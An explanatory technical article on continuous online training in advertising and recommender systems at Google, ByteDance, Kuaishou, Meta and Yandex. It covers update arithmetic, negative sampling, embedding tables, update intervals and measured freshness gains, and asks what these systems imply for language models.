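# Continuous online training in recommender and advertising systems as a precedent for language models

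## What is continuous training, and how does it differ from releasing a new model?

Continuous training means repeatedly updating a deployed model's weights based on its users' behavior, at intervals from minutes to a day. The weights are the numbers a model uses to turn its input into its output. Advertising and recommendation companies have worked this way for more than a decade. Developers of large language models mostly train a model on a stored dataset (batch training), release it under a name, and leave its weights unchanged until the next release.

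Suppose a person opens a short-video app and swipes past a cooking video after two seconds. The app logs the skip. A training program matches the log entry with the inputs the model used to score the video, compares the prediction with the skip, and adjusts some of the weights so that the same situation would produce a lower score. Minutes later, the servers that rank videos are using the adjusted weights. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Only part of the model is updated that often. The live service receives new values for the numbers attached to individual users and videos every few minutes, while the network shared by all users is updated once a day, when traffic is low.

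Online training is a form of continuous training in which a model learns from examples as they arrive, in time order and usually once each. The model keeps its name and design while its parameters gradually change, so users don't see a launch.

### The parts of a ranking model, and how engineers grade it

The model in this case is a ranking model, which scores candidate items or ads for a user, usually by predicting the chance of a click or some other action. *Kraken*, a paper by Xie, Ren and colleagues about the recommender at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, writes the score as P(y | u, x), the probability of an action y, such as a like, after user u views item x. Ranking is the second of two steps. The first, retrieval, uses simple models and hand-written rules to cut a catalog of possibly billions of items down to a few hundred.

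Click-through rate (CTR) is the share of times people click an item when a service shows it. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) uses CTR to show how precise the predictions behind Google's search ads have to be. For the query "yarn for sale", the model might predict a CTR of 15.3% for one shop's ad and 10.4% for another's. Both shops sell yarn, and general knowledge of language would not be enough to predict those two numbers.

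The model receives users, videos and search words as bare identifiers. To compute with them, it keeps an embedding for each one, which is a learned list of numbers representing that identifier. Kurian, Sardashti and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Machine Learning Training Infrastructure for Online Ads Recommendation*, give the example of a table with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, where each row is the embedding of one identifier. When the model trains on the skipped cooking video, it changes the rows for that viewer and that video and leaves almost all other rows as they were. Engineers call these rows sparse parameters, because each example uses and updates only a few of them. The rows feed into a neural network, whose weights are called dense parameters because every example uses and can change them. Xie and colleagues report that sparse parameters take up more than 99.99% of the memory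 at Kuaishou.

A common metric for such a model is AUC, the probability that it scores a random clicked example above a random unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. At an AUC of 0.8, the model would score the clicked example higher in about 80 of 100 such pairs. AUC measures only the order of the scores, so halving every predicted click rate would not change it. Anil and colleagues explain that Google's ad system also needs the predicted rates to be accurate, because it must decide whether to show any ad at all.

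Another common way to evaluate a recommender is an A/B test, which divides live users between two versions of a service and compares their behavior. Yandex Music ran one on smart speakers to compare Sona, a new recommender built as a single model, with its old chain of models. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the group with Sona had 4.53% more active users and 6.30% more total listening time. The test compared two whole systems, so it does not isolate the effect of updating weights often.

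In reinforcement learning, a policy is a model seen as choosing actions, and a reward is the number that training is meant to increase. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified example from a code editor whose model offers suggestions to programmers. The reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. A policy that maximizes this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%. In a video app, the action could be the choice of video, and the reward could be 1 for a video watched to the end. The ranking models at Google and Kuaishou, however, learn to predict what the user will do, and a later step (a sort or an auction) turns those predictions into a choice.

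### How often the weights change

Named releases are among the slowest ways to update a model. In September 2025 Jain wrote that most language model providers train on static datasets or pay people to label data, and give users a new model only every few months. A developer can change anything about the model in a new release, including its size and architecture, and can test it for as long as it likes before the public uses it.

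Periodic retraining is more frequent and less formal than releasing a new model. A company runs batch training again on a more recent dataset and swaps in the result. The weights don't change between runs. A continuously trained model also begins with a large batch run. At Google, an ad model first trains on many months of logged events, typically on 64 to 256 of the company's TPU chips, and catches up to the present within a couple of days. After that, it trains only on new events as they stream in. Kurian and colleagues report that 1 to 4 chips are enough for this phase, since the model can train on new data only as fast as users produce it.

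In daily incremental training, each run starts from the previous day's weights and trains on one day of data. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (2025) describes a hybrid system that trains the full model every day, saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights at that point), and makes smaller updates from that checkpoint during the following day. The smaller updates freeze the dense parameters and change only the sparse tables, to keep the model's internal representation of each user stable.

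Google's ad models train in cycles of, for example, an hour. The code editor company Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect the data for its next step. Other companies have used shorter intervals. Kuaishou tested a model that it updated every five minutes, and Yandex Music sends new weights to its servers every ten minutes.

New data can take much longer to reach a deployed model than the interval between updates. Yandex's trainer delivers weights every 10 minutes, but the *Sona Technical Report* gives a median of 45 minutes between a listener's action and the arrival of a model trained on it, and 60 minutes at the 99th percentile. The system waits at least 15 minutes to see how a listening session turns out, then builds the training example, trains on it and uploads the updated weights. In other systems, model size adds delay. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate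 in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* that copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte embedding table over a 100-gigabit network takes more than 26 minutes.

Different parts of a product can also sit at different points on the scale. Sona's engineers compute offline the codes that represent music tracks, then keep them fixed. They refresh a large "teacher" model, whose scores the served model learns to imitate, every 24 hours. The served model itself changes every ten minutes.

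Continuous training means updating a model's weights at intervals of a day or less. Besides being more frequent than releases, these updates each start from the previous weights and train mostly on users' reactions to items that earlier versions selected for them. Version names also become less useful. A service that updates every ten minutes produces 144 sets of weights a day, so an engineer needs a timestamp to identify which set produced a given recommendation.

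### Changes that leave the weights alone

A service can respond to a person quickly without changing the model's weights, which is hard to tell apart from continuous training from the outside. Most often, it does this by giving the model fresh input. Sona's input, for example, includes the listener's history. Yandex keeps the last 72 hours of that history, up to 1,000 events per person, in a profile that it writes directly from the stream of user actions. Once a skipped track is in the profile, the next request includes it in the model's input, and the same weights can produce different recommendations. Training updates the weights to reflect the skip later. The new profile entry affects only that listener's recommendations, whereas a changed weight can alter the scores computed for people who never heard the track.

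Retrieval also causes confusion, partly because the word has two meanings. In a recommender, it means the first selection of candidates, and a service can add a new video to the candidate pool without any training. In a language model product, it usually means a search that adds documents to the model's input, so an answer may contain this morning's news even though the weights date from last year.

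With stored user memory, an assistant saves a note, for example that the user prefers metric units, and the software inserts it into later conversations. In a loose sense the product has learned something about the person, though it can feel as if the model has. When a developer edits the prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, all users get a somewhat different assistant the next day.

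Changing the history, retrieved documents, notes or instructions supplied with a request changes the model's input, while continuous training changes its weights. In principle, rerunning an old request with exactly the same input can distinguish the two. If the result differs, apart from any randomness in how the system produces its output, the weights have changed. Changes to the weights are also harder to undo. Deleting a note or restoring the old prompt cleanly removes the effect of the change, but the effect of one skip on the weights is mixed in with the effects of millions of other events.

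### Concept drift, and why clicks go stale faster than grammar

The main reason companies give for continuous training is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between a model's input and what it must predict. The same ad for the same yarn query may earn a CTR of 15.3% in November and much less in June. Anil and colleagues contrast this with translation, where the right answer stays the same for far longer. Xie and colleagues describe users' interests on mobile apps as seasonal and sensitive to trends, and mention videos that a service should promote for only a few days.

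New items make the problem worse. In the slides for their 2020 conference talk, Xie and colleagues reported that Kuaishou received 10 million new user uploads a day, on top of a store of more than 20 billion videos, and produced 2 million new training examples every second. A video uploaded an hour ago has no useful embedding because hardly anyone has reacted to it. Engineers call this the cold-start problem, and it applies to new users too. Strictly speaking, it is not drift, because tastes may be unchanged and the model just has no data on the new item or user.

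A frozen model suffers from both problems at once, and measurements rarely separate them. On data from ByteDance, Yu and colleagues found that a model's accuracy declined quickly while it served without updates and recovered sharply after each update. They also found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance production system changed within ten minutes. This second figure is weak evidence that tastes change quickly, because training alters an embedding whenever its user or item appears in the data. The figure largely reflects how many users and items appear in ten minutes.

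Liu and colleagues write that visual and linguistic patterns hardly develop over centuries, while a user's interest can shift from one minute to the next. They offer this contrast as motivation and do not measure it. The claim about language is fair for grammar but less so for what people now ask language models for, because facts and software libraries change. A model whose weights date from the spring may recommend a library function that the maintainers removed in the summer.

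Drift is still much slower for language models than for recommenders, since most of what a language model has learned about English syntax or arithmetic will be just as useful next year. Drift also doesn't always require changing the weights. A developer can often supply a changed fact through retrieval, much as Yandex supplies a listener's changed mood through the listener's profile. A recommender is less able to avoid a weight update when it lacks an embedding for a new video, because the embedding is itself a set of weights.

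### From 2013 to 2026

McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described the model behind Google's search ads as a single layer with billions of coefficients, which trained on each example once and updated quickly as clicks and non-clicks came in. Facebook's *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) presented a click model that combined decision trees with logistic regression, for a service with more than 750 million daily users and over 1 million advertisers. Both models were small and simple by later standards. Kraken brought online training to deep networks with terabytes of parameters in 2020, and ByteDance published Monolith in 2022. In 2025, Kurian and colleagues stated that ad models require continuous online training because user preferences and advertisers' inventories change so fast. Sona's ten-minute loop dates from August 2026.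 *Gryphon-v2*, from the same month, reports the same interval for a model that typically serves with training data less than an hour old. Sona builds on the original Gryphon design, so the two are hardly independent evidence, but Google and ByteDance also argue for continuous training based on their own systems.

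## How does a click become a changed weight?

Google's 2013 ad model is simple enough that one of its updates can be worked through by hand. Later deep networks have more kinds of weights and more supporting infrastructure, but they repeat the same cycle of prediction, outcome and correction.

### One update by hand

McMahan and colleagues represent each pairing of a search and an ad as a list of features, such as the words in the query and the text of the ad. The list, written x, can have billions of entries, but for any one ad only a few hundred of them differ from zero. Each feature has one weight. To score an ad, the model multiplies every feature value by its weight, adds up the products, and converts the sum a into a probability:

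p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

A sum of 0 gives a probability, p, of 50%, and a sum of about −3.9 gives 2%. Statisticians call the sum, a, the log odds because it equals the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p).

After the ad has appeared, the system records the outcome y, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Training tries to reduce the logistic loss, which is −ln p after a click and −ln(1 − p) after a non-click. A click therefore costs 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 3.9 if the model gave it 0.02. The gradient is the rate at which the loss grows as each weight grows, and for this model it has a very simple form:

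g = (p − y)x

After a click, p − y is negative, so reducing the loss means raising the weights of the features that were present, whereas after a non-click it means lowering them. An absent feature has a value of 0, so its gradient is also 0 and its weight doesn't change. One click therefore changes only a few hundred of the model's billions of weights.

The plainest training rule, online gradient descent, subtracts ηg from the weights after each example. The number η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Google's engineers departed from this rule by giving every weight its own learning rate, and they explain the reason with ten coins. In each round someone flips one coin, and the model has to learn each coin's chance of heads. Standard theory recommends a shared rate that shrinks over time, for example as 1/√t in round t. If the tenth coin has its first flip in round 10,000, the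 shared rate has already fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, and the flip hardly moves an estimate that rests on no data at all. Separate rates avoid this. The rate for one weight is

η = α / (β + √n)

where n is the sum of the squares of all that weight's past gradients, α sets the overall step size, and β keeps the first steps from being too large. A weight with a long history takes small steps and a new one takes large steps.

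McMahan and colleagues compared two models that were identical except that one had a separate learning rate for each weight, and they tuned α for each model. Using separate rates cut AUC loss, which is 1 minus AUC, by 11.2%, in a setting where they considered a 1% cut large. A cut of 11.2% would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.822.

They also changed how the program stores and computes the weights. Their algorithm is FTRL-Proximal, short for "Follow The (Proximally) Regularized Leader". After each example it picks the weights that minimize a sum of three terms: the total of all past gradients multiplied by the candidate weights, a penalty for moving far from earlier weights, and a number λ1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This sounds as if the program would need its whole history, but two running numbers per weight are enough. One is n, from the learning rate. The other, z,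 accumulates gradients. When the model needs a weight, it computes it as follows:

- If |z| ≤ λ1, then w = 0.
- Otherwise, w = −(z − sgn(z)·λ1) / ((β + √n)/α + λ2), where sgn(z) is the sign of z.

The number λ1 is thus a threshold that the accumulated evidence has to cross before the weight leaves zero, and λ2 pulls every weight toward zero. Once the outcome is known, the program computes the gradient g and updates both numbers:

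- z becomes z + g − w(√(n + g²) − √n)/α.
- n becomes n + g².

The last term in the rule for z adjusts for the change in the learning rate since the previous step. When λ1 and λ2 are both 0, the result matches ordinary gradient descent exactly.

Take α = 0.1, β = 1, λ2 = 0, and an ad with a single feature whose value is 1. Nothing has happened yet, so z, n and w are all 0, and the model predicts 0.5. The user clicks. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so z becomes −0.5 and n becomes 0.25. With λ1 = 0, the new weight is 0.5 / ((1 + 0.5)/0.1) = 0.5/15, or about 0.033, and the next prediction for the same ad is 0.508. With λ1 = 1, the size of z is only 0.5, below the threshold, so the weight is still 0 and the prediction is still 0.500. Carrying the same arithmetic on for two more clicks gives this:

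| | Weight, λ1 = 0 | Prediction | Weight, λ1 = 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any click | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After one click | 0.033 | 0.508 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After two clicks | 0.062 | 0.516 | 0 | 0.500 |
| After three clicks | 0.088 | 0.522 | 0.027 | 0.507 |

In the λ1 = 0 columns, the steps get smaller because the prediction error and the learning rate both fall. For a feature with 10,000 past gradients of about 0.5 each, √n is 50 and the learning rate is about 0.002. One more click would then move the weight by roughly 0.001, a thirtieth as far as the first click moved it. If the feature is the word "yarn", every later search for yarn by any user uses the new weight.

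The threshold exists to save memory. Google copies the trained model to many data centers, and the copies can leave out every weight that equals zero. Ordinary gradient descent almost never produces an exact zero, even with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. The engineers also tried a cruder rule, which holds a weight at zero until its feature has appeared a set number of times and then trains it normally. That rule needed more than three times as many nonzero weights to match the accuracy of FTRL-Proximal.

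Some weight changes are too small to store exactly. Google stores each weight in 16 bits, in increments of 2^(−13), or about 0.00012. At a learning rate of 0.002, a non-click on an ad with a predicted click rate of 2% calls for a change of only 0.00004. Ordinary rounding would discard that change, so even thousands of such non-clicks in a row would leave the weight where it started. The program therefore rounds at random, with probabilities that make the average change correct. In this example, it moves the weight a full increment about one time in three. McMahan and colleagues found no measurable loss compared with 64-bit numbers, and the method uses 75% less memory for weights.

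### From a like to a training example

In a live service, the outcome arrives separately from the features that produced the prediction, sometimes days later, so the service has to match the two before it can do the arithmetic above. The Monolith paper gives a fuller account of how a company does this.

Liu and colleagues name one product that uses Monolith: BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation service that ByteDance sells to other businesses. They also report experiments on one ads model and one recommendation model, both in production. They don't describe TikTok's feed as a whole, so the design below is evidence of how ByteDance builds such systems but only indirect evidence about the TikTok app. Their released code, which runs on Google's TensorFlow, doesn't show which apps use it either.

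Suppose a user of such a service likes a video. When the service ranked that video, it logged the features it used to compute the score. The like goes into a separate log. Both logs are queues in Kafka, a program that holds streams of messages for other programs to read. Another program, the joiner, reads both queues and matches each action to its features using a key that is unique to each request and appears in both records. It can't match them by order of arrival because the like may arrive before the features.

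Someone may buy a product days after seeing it, and the features of every item shown in the meantime would not fit in memory, so the joiner keeps recent features in memory and moves older ones to disk. When an action arrives, the joiner looks in memory first and then on disk. It is also unclear what the model should learn while a purchase this late is still pending. Logging the features at the time of the request also keeps later actions out of them. If the joiner recomputed them later, a feature such as "number of videos this user has liked" would already include the like that the model is supposed to predict.

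The joiner writes the finished example, features plus outcome, to another Kafka queue. A training machine can read it straight from the queue within the online loop, or a separate job can copy it to long-term storage for batch training. ByteDance needs batch training when engineers change the model's architecture and have to train the new version on historical data. Even then, the model trains on each stored example only once.

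Monolith splits training between workers, which do the computing, and parameter servers, which hold the weights. A worker that picks up the liked video requests the embeddings for this user and this video, along with the dense parameters, from the training parameter servers. It computes the prediction and the gradients, then sends the updates back. A separate set of parameter servers answers live requests, so the like doesn't affect recommendations until the new values reach those servers.

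### Throwing away most of the non-clicks

Before training, both companies discard most of the examples in which the user did nothing. Clicks are rare. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) analyzes a ByteDance ad dataset with about one click for every 80 non-clicks. Dropping non-clicks saves storage and computing time, but it makes clicks look more common than they are. For example, 1,000 showings of an ad with a true CTR of 2% would produce 20 clicks and 980 non-clicks. If the system keeps all 20 clicks and a tenth of the non-clicks, 118 examples remain, and a model trained on them would predict a CTR of 17%. An auction that used this prediction would badly overvalue the ad.

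In 2013 Google corrected for the discarded non-clicks by giving more weight to the ones it kept. The system keeps every search in which the user clicked at least one ad, and a fraction r of the searches without a click. It multiplies the loss on each example from the unclicked searches by 1/r, so with r = 0.1 each one counts ten times. McMahan and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected loss unchanged. An example kept with probability s and weighted by 1/s contributes, on average, s × (1/s) × loss + (1 − s) × 0, which is the original loss. In their experiments, even fairly aggressive discarding had very little effect on accuracy.

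ByteDance corrects the prediction instead of the training data. If the system keeps each non-click with probability π, the odds of a click in the remaining examples are 1/π times the true odds. The model's log odds are therefore too high by −ln π, and the serving system can correct them by adding ln π. In the example, the odds in the reduced data are 20/98, or 0.204, so the log odds are −1.59. Adding ln 0.1, or −2.30, gives −3.89, which corresponds to a click probability of 2%.

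Liu and colleagues apply the correction during serving and cite Wang and colleagues, two of whom worked at ByteDance, for the mathematics. Their version puts the term inside the training loss. If g(x) is the model's own log odds for an example with features x, training on the reduced data uses the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x) − l)), with l = −ln π(x)

The term l accounts for the distortion, so g(x) converges on the true log odds. With a constant sampling rate, the two versions are equivalent. Including the term in training is useful when the rate varies between examples, because the serving system then doesn't need the rate for each request.

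Wang and colleagues also explain why so few non-clicks are enough. They prove that, when positives are rare, the error of the estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√N1, where N1 is the number of positives, and does not depend on the total number of examples. Once the model has plenty of non-clicks for each click, another non-click adds almost nothing. Their simulation supports this. When they increased a dataset from 1,000 examples, about 32 of them positive, to 1,000,000 examples with about 256 positives, the variance of the estimates fell about ninefold, close to the eightfold growth in positives and far short of the thousandfold growth in data. In the mathematical limit, discarding negatives does not make the estimates noisier as long as the remaining negatives still far outnumber the positives, but cutting them down to the same number as the positives does.

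In that harsher range, the choice of correction matters. With Google's method, a non-click that survived at odds of one in a thousand counts a thousand times, and a few such examples can dominate a training step. With the log odds method, the same example shifts the calculation by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Wang and colleagues prove that their log odds estimator never has a higher variance than the weighted one. They tested both methods by training a neural network on more than 300 billion records from a month of ByteDance's ad traffic, in a single pass ordered by timestamp. The log odds correction gave a slightly higher AUC at moderate sampling rates and a clearly higher one when very few negatives survived.

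The one-line argument for Google's weights holds for any model, whereas the proof for the log odds method assumes that the model's form can express the true click probabilities, a limitation Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Google still used inverse weights in 2022, according to *On the Factory Floor*, though Anil and colleagues warn there that very small sampling rates produce large weights and can make a model unstable. By then Google was also discarding some of the examples that a teacher model, trained in advance on all the data, already predicted well, and some in which the ad was so far down the page that the user probably never saw it. Together these methods cut the training data to less than a quarter of its original size without a significant loss in accuracy.

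### A separate row for every user and video

A like changes the embeddings of just one user and one video if each has its own row in the embedding table. Many systems don't guarantee this, because their tables have a fixed number of rows and they use a hash function, a formula that turns an ID into a row number, to assign IDs to rows. As the service grows, more IDs collide, meaning they land on the same row. Two videos that collide share one embedding, so a user who skips a cooking video also lowers the score of some unrelated clip. Liu and colleagues point out that collisions do harm in practice because a small group of users and items accounts for so much of the traffic. The usual defense of hashing, that collisions are harmless, assumes that IDs are evenly spread.

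An earlier ByteDance model allowed 2^48 possible IDs but used only two tables of about 17 million rows each. It divided each ID by 2^24, looked up a row in one table by the quotient and a row in the other by the remainder, and added the two. Each ID had its own pair of rows, but up to 17 million possible IDs shared each row, so training on one video also changed the embeddings of others.

Monolith stores rows in a cuckoo hash table, which never puts two IDs in one slot. It uses two tables, each with its own hash function, and an ID has one possible slot in each. If a new ID's slot in the first table is occupied, the new ID takes it and the displaced ID moves to its slot in the second table, which may displace another ID in turn. If the moves form a loop, the program rebuilds the tables with new hash functions. Looking up an ID takes at most two checks, however large the table. In ByteDance's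 tests, models with collision-free tables predicted better than models with collisions.

Monolith limits which IDs get a row in the table and removes old rows, because a table with a row for every ID would soon fill the memory. An ID gets a row only after it has appeared a certain number of times, and a second filter admits IDs at random to save more space. Rows expire after a set period without activity. Engineers tune the threshold for each model and the expiry time for each table. Liu and colleagues justify filtering IDs by the long tail of their data, in which popular IDs may occur millions of times and unpopular ones no more than ten.

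Google had met the same problem in 2013. In some of its models, half of all distinct features occurred only once in billions of training examples. McMahan and colleagues tried adding each new feature with a small fixed probability every time it appeared, so that common features were added quickly and most rare ones were not. With a probability of 3%, this saved 60% of the memory in training and raised AUC loss by 0.02%. A filter that counted appearances and added a feature after its second did better, saving 66% of the memory and raising AUC loss by 0.008%. They also tried hashing features into a smaller space, but couldn't go below several billion features without a visible loss.

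These rules work against the aim of reacting quickly to new material because they prolong a new video's cold start. Until the video has gathered several views, the model can base its predictions only on general features, such as who made it. A high threshold saves memory but delays learning about new items, which stand to gain the most from continuous training. Liu and colleagues don't report how they set the threshold.

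Meta has used a fixed-size table in production for Instagram Reels since late 2025. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this table is also free of collisions and that, when it is full, the next new video takes the least recently used slot. In Monolith, each row holds a video's embedding as a set of weights that change only as users react to that video. At Instagram, part of the network, the item tower, computes the embedding from the video's features, and the table stores the result so that the live service doesn't have to run the item tower for each of about a thousand candidates. A new video can therefore have a usable embedding before anyone has watched it.

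Meta's engineers write these results into the table with a small trick. They treat the difference between the old row M and the new result e as if it were a gradient, and apply gradient descent with a learning rate of 1:

M − 1 × (M − e) = e

The step replaces the old row exactly with the new one, and the training software needs no separate copying mechanism. If a video has no stored row, the service computes embeddings of a few general features, such as the author and the topic, at request time and uses those instead.

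### Embeddings every minute, the network once a day

The like has now changed two rows on the training servers, and those rows must be copied to the live service. Replacing the whole model would be impractical. Liu and colleagues report that their production models are several terabytes in size, so a full copy takes time, strains the network, and requires the serving machines to hold the old and new versions in memory together. The service also can't pause while the copy arrives.

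Monolith's training servers keep a list of the IDs whose embeddings have changed since the last transfer, called touched keys. Every minute or so, they send only those embeddings to the serving servers, which swap them in while continuing to answer requests. Liu and colleagues give an example in which 100,000 IDs change in a minute and each embedding has 1,024 numbers of 4 bytes. Each embedding then takes 4 KB, and the minute's update is about 400 MB. Spread evenly over the minute, that is about 55 megabits per second, which an ordinary office network could carry.

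The dense parameters are sent only once a day, even though they take up little space. If a four-terabyte model had the same proportions as Kuaishou's, where sparse parameters fill more than 99.99% of the memory, its dense parameters would take less than 400 MB. Sending them every minute would at most double the traffic. Liu and colleagues mainly argue that dense parameters need updating less often because they change much more slowly than embeddings. They attribute this to momentum, a training method that carries part of each past step into the next one. Every example contributes to a dense weight's momentum, so a few new examples barely change it, whereas an embedding is updated only when its ID appears in the data.

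As a result, the live model combines embeddings and a network that never existed together in training. At six in the evening, for example, it uses embeddings from the past minute with a network from the night before, although the training servers adjusted those embeddings to work with a newer network. Liu and colleagues write that they have seen no conspicuous loss from the mismatch, but they give no measurement of it. They also support their claim that dense parameters change slowly with reasoning alone. Both claims are plausible for a model that has already trained on a long history, but riskier just after a change that forces the network to relearn something.

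In 2022, ByteDance considered a transfer every minute the most frequent it could manage. By 2026, Na and colleagues considered that too slow for the embeddings of new videos. Their trainer sends changed rows to the live service every 15 seconds, and a new embedding arrives about 20 seconds after training produces it. Under Meta's previous design, this took about five minutes for new videos, and the live service computed its stored embeddings with a copy of the network that could be hours old. The old design also read video features from a table that lagged by several hours, while training used current ones. Together with missing rows, these mismatches made the live model's predictions 5 to 12% worse than training had suggested, by a measure based on the logistic loss. This suggests that Monolith's mixture of old and new parts could also make predictions worse, although Meta's live model had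 stale inputs as well as stale weights.

### What a crashed server costs

The training servers hold the only up-to-date copy of the weights, so a crash could destroy recent learning. The standard protection is to save regular checkpoints, which Liu and colleagues call snapshots. ByteDance's engineers saw almost no loss of quality when they lengthened the interval between snapshots to a day, though they had expected a model updated every minute to need them more often.

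They explain this with a calculation. Suppose 1,000 parameter servers share the model's weights, and each has a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One server then fails about every ten days. If the service has 15 million daily users, spread evenly across the servers, each server holds the embeddings of 15,000 users. When a failed server restarts from its snapshot, the model loses up to one day of what it learned from those users. That is 0.1% of users every ten days, or 0.01% per day on average. The failed server also held a thousandth of the dense parameters, but these change so slowly that losing a day of updates is unimportant.

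The estimate is slightly too high, because a crash can happen at any time between two snapshots and the average loss is nearer half a day. But it counts only users, and the same server also held a thousandth of the videos. A video posted that morning would lose everything the training servers had learned about it, which would affect everyone who might have seen it. The estimate also assumes that servers fail independently, whereas a power cut that took down 100 servers at once would erase a day's learning about 1.5 million users. The reasoning supports daily snapshots for ordinary hardware faults, and it fits what ByteDance observed.

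Google chose the opposite policy for its ad models. Kurian and colleagues describe a controller program that runs training in roughly hourly cycles, which they call epochs. At the end of an epoch, the controller makes every machine finish its outstanding work and stop, then writes a checkpoint. This guarantees that all parts of the checkpoint come from the same moment. If anything fails during the epoch, the controller discards that epoch's work, reloads the last checkpoint, and trains on the same events again. Each event therefore affects the surviving weights exactly once. The drawbacks are a pause about every hour and repeated work after failures. Other jobs and maintenance often interrupt training in Google's shared data centers, and even with advance warning, the system saves the progress of only 61% of the interrupted epochs.

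Neither paper compares the two policies, and each may be right for its own company's system. Losing half a day of one person's skips might make a video feed slightly worse for that person. An ad model's predictions affect what advertisers pay in an auction. Many Google teams also compare experimental models trained on the same data, which is easier if no events are missing.

### Google's ad models after 2013

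By 2022 Google had replaced the single layer of weights with a deep network. Anil and colleagues describe a model that turns every feature into an embedding, joins the embeddings into one long vector, and passes it through several layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last step is the same sigmoid function as in 2013, and the main loss is still the logistic loss, so an update still begins with the error p − y. Training now uses calculus to carry that error back through every layer, so one click contributes to changes in all the dense parameters as well as in the embeddings of its own features.

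A click no longer changes a weight on its own. Google's TPU chips are efficient only when they process many examples together, so a single training step can cover millions of examples. The system adds up their gradients before changing any weight. The worked example, in which one click leads to one new weight, is therefore only an approximation.

Google's 2022 model still gives each weight its own learning rate. It uses AdaGrad, which divides each step by the square root of the weight's summed squared gradients. Anil and colleagues give a reason specific to online training. Engineers who train on a fixed dataset usually lower the learning rate on a schedule that ends when the data does, but a continuously trained model has no known end. In Google's tests, such schedules did worse than AdaGrad, whose steps depend only on the gradients so far. For the dense parameters, the company later added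 Distributed Shampoo, which also accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together. To avoid designing a new schedule, the engineers took the direction of each step from Shampoo and its size from AdaGrad. Training took about 10% longer, and AUC, computed within each search, rose by 0.44%. The engineers consider a change of 0.1% significant.

Models also still make a single pass over the logged examples in time order, more than 100 billion of them in the 2022 system. The one exception Kurian and colleagues mention is that the controller can hand out old events again when they have received new labels.

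The 2025 paper mostly adds detail about efficiency. Google trains on historical data with many chips, which together have enough memory for the embedding tables. It then switches to a few chips for live data. If the tables no longer fit, Google moves them to ordinary servers, much like the parameter servers in Monolith, and each training step has to fetch rows over the network. With hundreds of tables and tens of processor cores, this meant thousands of requests to each server per step. Engineers bundled these into one exchange per batch, which made training on live data 6 to 10% faster.

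Live data also takes more computation to prepare. A shared service converts raw historical logs into model inputs once and reuses the result for an average of 22 models. It can't do this for the newest events, because later processing, such as spam detection, may still alter them, so each continuously trained model prepares its own inputs. On average, this work takes 0.4 times the capacity of the processors attached to a model's TPUs during historical training and 1.3 times during live training.

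Google also accepts a little staleness within its otherwise strict system. One part of a TPU handles embeddings and another handles the dense layers, and each would sit idle while the other worked. To avoid this, Google lets the embedding part start on the next batch before the dense part has finished the current one, so the embeddings receive their gradients one step late. Kurian and colleagues tested this offline and on live traffic and found no noticeable effect on quality in any of the models they studied.

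## How much do fresher weights improve predictions?

ByteDance sends new embeddings to its live service every minute because fresher weights predict better. Liu and colleagues support this with a simulation on public data and a test on live traffic, which produced very different figures. Studies from Microsoft and Meta help explain why the gain varies so much.

### ByteDance's two experiments

For the simulation, Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of seven days of display ads, in time order, from the advertising company Criteo. They trained a standard click model on the first five days and split the last two into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. For each piece, they copied the latest weights into the serving model, measured its AUC on that piece, and only then trained on that piece. Scoring a model on new examples before training on them is called progressive validation. Anil and colleagues explain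 that Google evaluates its ad models this way because it can then use every example for both testing and training.

The number of pieces sets the interval between updates. Liu and colleagues give AUC on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Interval between updates | AUC with updates | AUC of the batch model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

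Updating every five hours gives about two thirds of the largest gain in the table, and updating hourly gives more than 90%. Shortening the interval to half an hour adds only 0.02 percentage points, or two more correctly ordered pairs out of every 10,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but their simulation stops at half an hour, so it doesn't measure the gain from updating every minute. It also copies all the weights at each update, whereas the live system sends the dense parameters only once a day.

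The live test compared online training with batch training on one of ByteDance's production ad models. AUC was 14.0% to 18.1% higher with online training on each of seven days, and 16.0% higher on average. Liu and colleagues don't say how they computed the percentages or how old the batch model was.

The size of a 16% gain depends heavily on the formula. If the batch model had an AUC of 0.75, a 16% increase in the AUC itself would raise it to 0.87, but a 16% increase in the part above 0.5, the score for random guessing, would raise it to only 0.79. Even so, the formula can't explain the whole gap between the two experiments. The best simulated gain, 0.37, is a 0.5% increase in AUC, a 1.3% increase in the part above 0.5, or a 1.8% cut in AUC loss, all far below 16%.

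The age of the batch model may explain much of the rest. In the simulation, the batch model is never more than two days old. A model left unchanged for a month would have no trained embeddings for any ad launched in that month, and its AUC could be much lower. But if the live batch model was fixed and going stale quickly, the improvement from online training should have grown each day. It didn't clearly grow, at 14.4% on the first day and 15.2% on the last. Perhaps ByteDance refreshed the batch model during the test, or the model was already so old that another week made little difference. The two versions may also have differed in something other than freshness. The live test is good evidence that online training helped this model, but it doesn't show how much a shorter interval between updates would help.

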